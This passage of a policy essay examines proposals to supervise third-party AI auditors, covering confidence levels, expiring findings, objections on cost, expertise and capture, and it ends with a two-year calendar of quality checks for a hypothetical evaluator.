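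Auditors would state in every report how much confidence readers should have in it, on a four-level scale. Level 1 matches the best current practice. At Level 2, the auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on what the company says, and looks at the company as a whole. At Level 4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet. A supervisor could use the scale to catch evaluators that overstate their evidence, for example by claiming Level 2 for a report based mainly on documents the company selected.

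Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the conditions behind them change. For example, a report on a model with certain safeguards would lapse when the developer removed them. Reviewers could then also count how many of an evaluator's published conclusions were out of date but still on its website without a warning.

A supervisor would take years to set up because legislatures would have to pass laws. In the meantime, under the proposal, independent watchdogs would publish reports on audit quality at least every three months. They would measure whether auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, and whether audit reports contain enough detail for someone with similar access to repeat the work. They would also check audit reports against AEF-1, a standard for disclosing who did an assessment, what it covered, and what limits there were on access and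 publication.

The proposed funders for these watchdogs are AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers. Including AI companies seems unwise unless they pay into a common pool and have no say in who gets the money. Otherwise, they would be paying the people who judge their auditors, which creates the same kind of conflict of interest as paying the auditors directly.

### Objections to the proposal

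One objection is that there aren't enough experts. Anyone who can judge whether a test for dangerous biological knowledge works could also be designing such tests, so each person the supervisor hires leaves one fewer to work as an evaluator. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers, including graduate students, who have many of the right skills and might welcome the income. They acknowledge that this raises the problem of people moving between auditing and industry, since a student who audits a developer this year may want a job there next year.

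The shortage of experts is a weaker argument against reviews than it seems, because much of the work doesn't require rare expertise. An accountant can compare an evaluator's income from year to year, and a careful student can compare a draft with the published report. Reviews need experts mainly to settle disagreements about difficult cases and to write a second version of an analysis. A supervisor that divided the work this way might need only a few.

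Cost is a bigger problem for small evaluators. In August 2025, the Government Operations Agency estimated that an earlier version of California's register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The final law limits the fees to the reasonable cost of running the programme. If 20 auditors registered and split the whole cost equally, each would owe $250,000 to $500,000 a year. With 200 auditors, each would owe $25,000 to $50,000. A large accounting firm could easily pay either amount, but the higher one could force a non-profit with five employees to close.

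The agency could avoid this by charging each auditor a percentage of its audit revenue, or the state could pay part of the cost. Exempting small evaluators from review altogether would be a mistake. A small evaluator may be the only one that tests for a particular danger, and with few clients, it may depend more on each of them.

The California Chamber of Commerce raised a third objection when it opposed an earlier version of AB 1405. According to Citizen Portal, its representative, Laura Bennett, called the bill "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging AI auditors, and warned that a register without such standards would lead to inconsistent audits and distrust. But if a government fixes standards now, they could be out of date within a year, and an evaluator might have to keep running a useless test because the rules require it.

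Brundage and colleagues reply that a supervisor should keep the goals fixed and let the methods change. For instance, an evaluator might have to show that its tests bring out what a model can do, but could choose which tests to use. SB 813 takes a similar approach by letting applicants propose their own metrics. This is better than a fixed list, but general goals leave more room for argument, and a developer could look for an auditor whose interpretation suits it. The NRC had this problem in 2010, when vague criteria led to unpredictable verdicts.

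A supervisor could avoid much of the difficulty by measuring evaluators' errors first. It can check whether an evaluator missed a planted fault, or whether a second team got a very different result from the same transcripts, without an agreed standard for testing AI models. Standards for methods could come later, once there was evidence about which methods produce fewer errors. The Chamber's point applies most strongly to a register that lists auditors without measuring how good they are, which is roughly what AB 1405 creates.

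The last objection is that those being supervised could gain control of their supervisor. The PCAOB is not a reassuring model, since some of its staff leaked inspection plans to KPMG. AI has fewer companies and more money at stake. Existing evaluators might also use accreditation to keep out competitors, for example by supporting rules that only they can afford to follow. Staff of several evaluators contributed to the proposal. That doesn't make it wrong, but other people should write the rules on who may enter the market.

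The proposal's safeguards are funding from several sources, strict conflict-of-interest rules, and many board members from outside both the AI and auditing industries. Several governments would also be able to appoint and remove board members, so that no single government controlled the supervisor. These measures are reasonable, but a board with members from rival governments might be unable to agree on anything controversial, and outsiders may have to rely on industry experts to explain technical questions.

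Publishing the results of repeated tests would help more than any arrangement of board seats, because it would give a clearer warning when a supervisor is failing. If a supervisor reports that it found no errors at an evaluator in five years, while independent researchers keep finding them, readers will know that something is wrong with the supervisor.

Evaluators can also fear the companies they evaluate. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer could sue over a report that damaged its sales or share price, and that most evaluators have far less money than the developer. They propose legal protection for evaluators that act in good faith and follow good practice. Otherwise, an evaluator might soften its conclusions without being asked.

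A supervisor that repeats evaluators' work seems worth having, and the shortage of experts is a reason to start small. But evaluators don't need to wait for such a supervisor to be set up.

### A two-year calendar for one evaluator

The table below is for a hypothetical evaluator with 30 staff that has completed 40 evaluations in the past two years and expects to do another 40 in the next two. An ordinary evaluation consists of 200 tasks, each run five times, and one unit of computing is the amount it uses. The staff figures are rough estimates of the working days needed over the full two years, including those of outside reviewers.

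| When | Check | Staff days | Access | Computing | Can it start now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | List all past evaluations, define an error, and agree on events that trigger an early review | 10 | Own records and invoices | None | Yes |
| Every evaluation | Check the limits on the test environment beforehand, and read a few transcripts during and after the test | 20 | Own systems | Almost none | Yes |
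| Every month | Run the reference set once on an archived open-weight model | 24 | Stored model | 5 units | Yes |
| Months 4 and 16 | Mix 60 transcripts with known faults into the graders' ordinary work | 10 | Management's agreement | Almost none | Yes |
| Months 5 and 17 | Compare income, contracts, drafts and access requests with the previous year's, and interview staff in private | 40 | Confidential records | None | Partly |
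| Months 6, 12, 18 and 24 | Have current graders re-mark 100 old answers | 8 | Stored answers | Almost none | Yes |
| Months 8 to 10 | Outside team re-marks 20 transcripts from each past evaluation | 25 | Stored transcripts | Almost none | Partly |
| Months 8 to 10 | Outside team repeats six past evaluations with newly written code | 90 | The original models | 6 units | Only for open-weight models |
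| Month 11 | Publish a short report, then a full one | 10 | Permission to publish confidential details | None | After the checks |
| Month 12 | Take a proficiency test with other evaluators | 15 | A shared model | 1 unit | Once partners agree |
| Months 21 to 23 | A different outside reviewer tests whether the corrections worked | 20 | New test cases and the corrected system | 1 unit | After the corrections |

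The total is 272 working days. If each employee works 220 days a year, that is about 2 percent of the evaluator's staff time over two years. Correcting the faults would take more time, which nobody can estimate in advance.

Computing is a larger burden. The checks use 13 units, which adds about a third to the 40 used by the evaluations themselves. Almost half of the 13 units go to repeating six old evaluations. If money is short, the outside team could repeat only three, or run each task twice instead of five times and accept a less precise result.

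Six repeated evaluations are too few to rule out errors. If two of the 40 evaluations were wrong, a random sample of six would have only a 28 percent chance of including either of them. If eight were wrong, the chance would be 76 percent. The outside team therefore also re-marks 20 transcripts from each of the 40, which takes much less time. At 15 minutes each, the 800 transcripts take 25 working days. If the grader got 10 percent of the transcripts in an evaluation wrong, a sample of 20 would have about an 88 percent chance of containing at least one mistake. Re-marking can't reveal a badly designed task or a prompt that held the model back, so the team also needs to repeat some evaluations in full.

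An evaluator that already has the stored answers and an open-weight model can start five of the checks this month without a new law or a developer's permission: the initial list, the checks around each evaluation, the monthly reference set, the planted faults and the re-marking of old answers. Together they take 72 working days and 5 units of computing over two years. An evaluator that does only these will learn a good deal about its graders and procedure, but very little about its independence.

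The checks marked "partly" depend on contracts. An evaluator can compare its own income and drafts today, but it may need a developer's consent to show them to an outsider. For closed models, the developer also has to keep the old version available. The best time to ask for these terms is before signing the next contract, which could include one clause that lets a named reviewer read transcripts and drafts in confidence and another that requires the developer to preserve the tested model for two years. If a developer refuses, the evaluator should publish the refusal so readers know which of its reports nobody else can check.

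Until developers agree, the outside team can repeat only evaluations of open-weight models. It should still choose which ones to repeat at random, but it mustn't apply the results to closed models, because the evaluator may have had less time or worse access when testing those.

The evaluator shouldn't choose the outside team. One of its funders could pay a university to pick the team, as long as neither the funder nor the university has a stake in the results. The second reviewer, in month 21, should have a different background from the first. If the first team came from another AI evaluator, the second could be experienced auditors with one technical adviser.

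A five-person evaluator couldn't follow the whole calendar, because 272 days would be about 12 percent of its staff time. It will probably have done fewer evaluations, so it would have less re-marking to do. It could also share a reference set and an archived model with other small evaluators, and have the outside team repeat one evaluation instead of six. It should keep the planted faults, because they take only ten days and are the only check here in which somebody knows the right answer beforehand.
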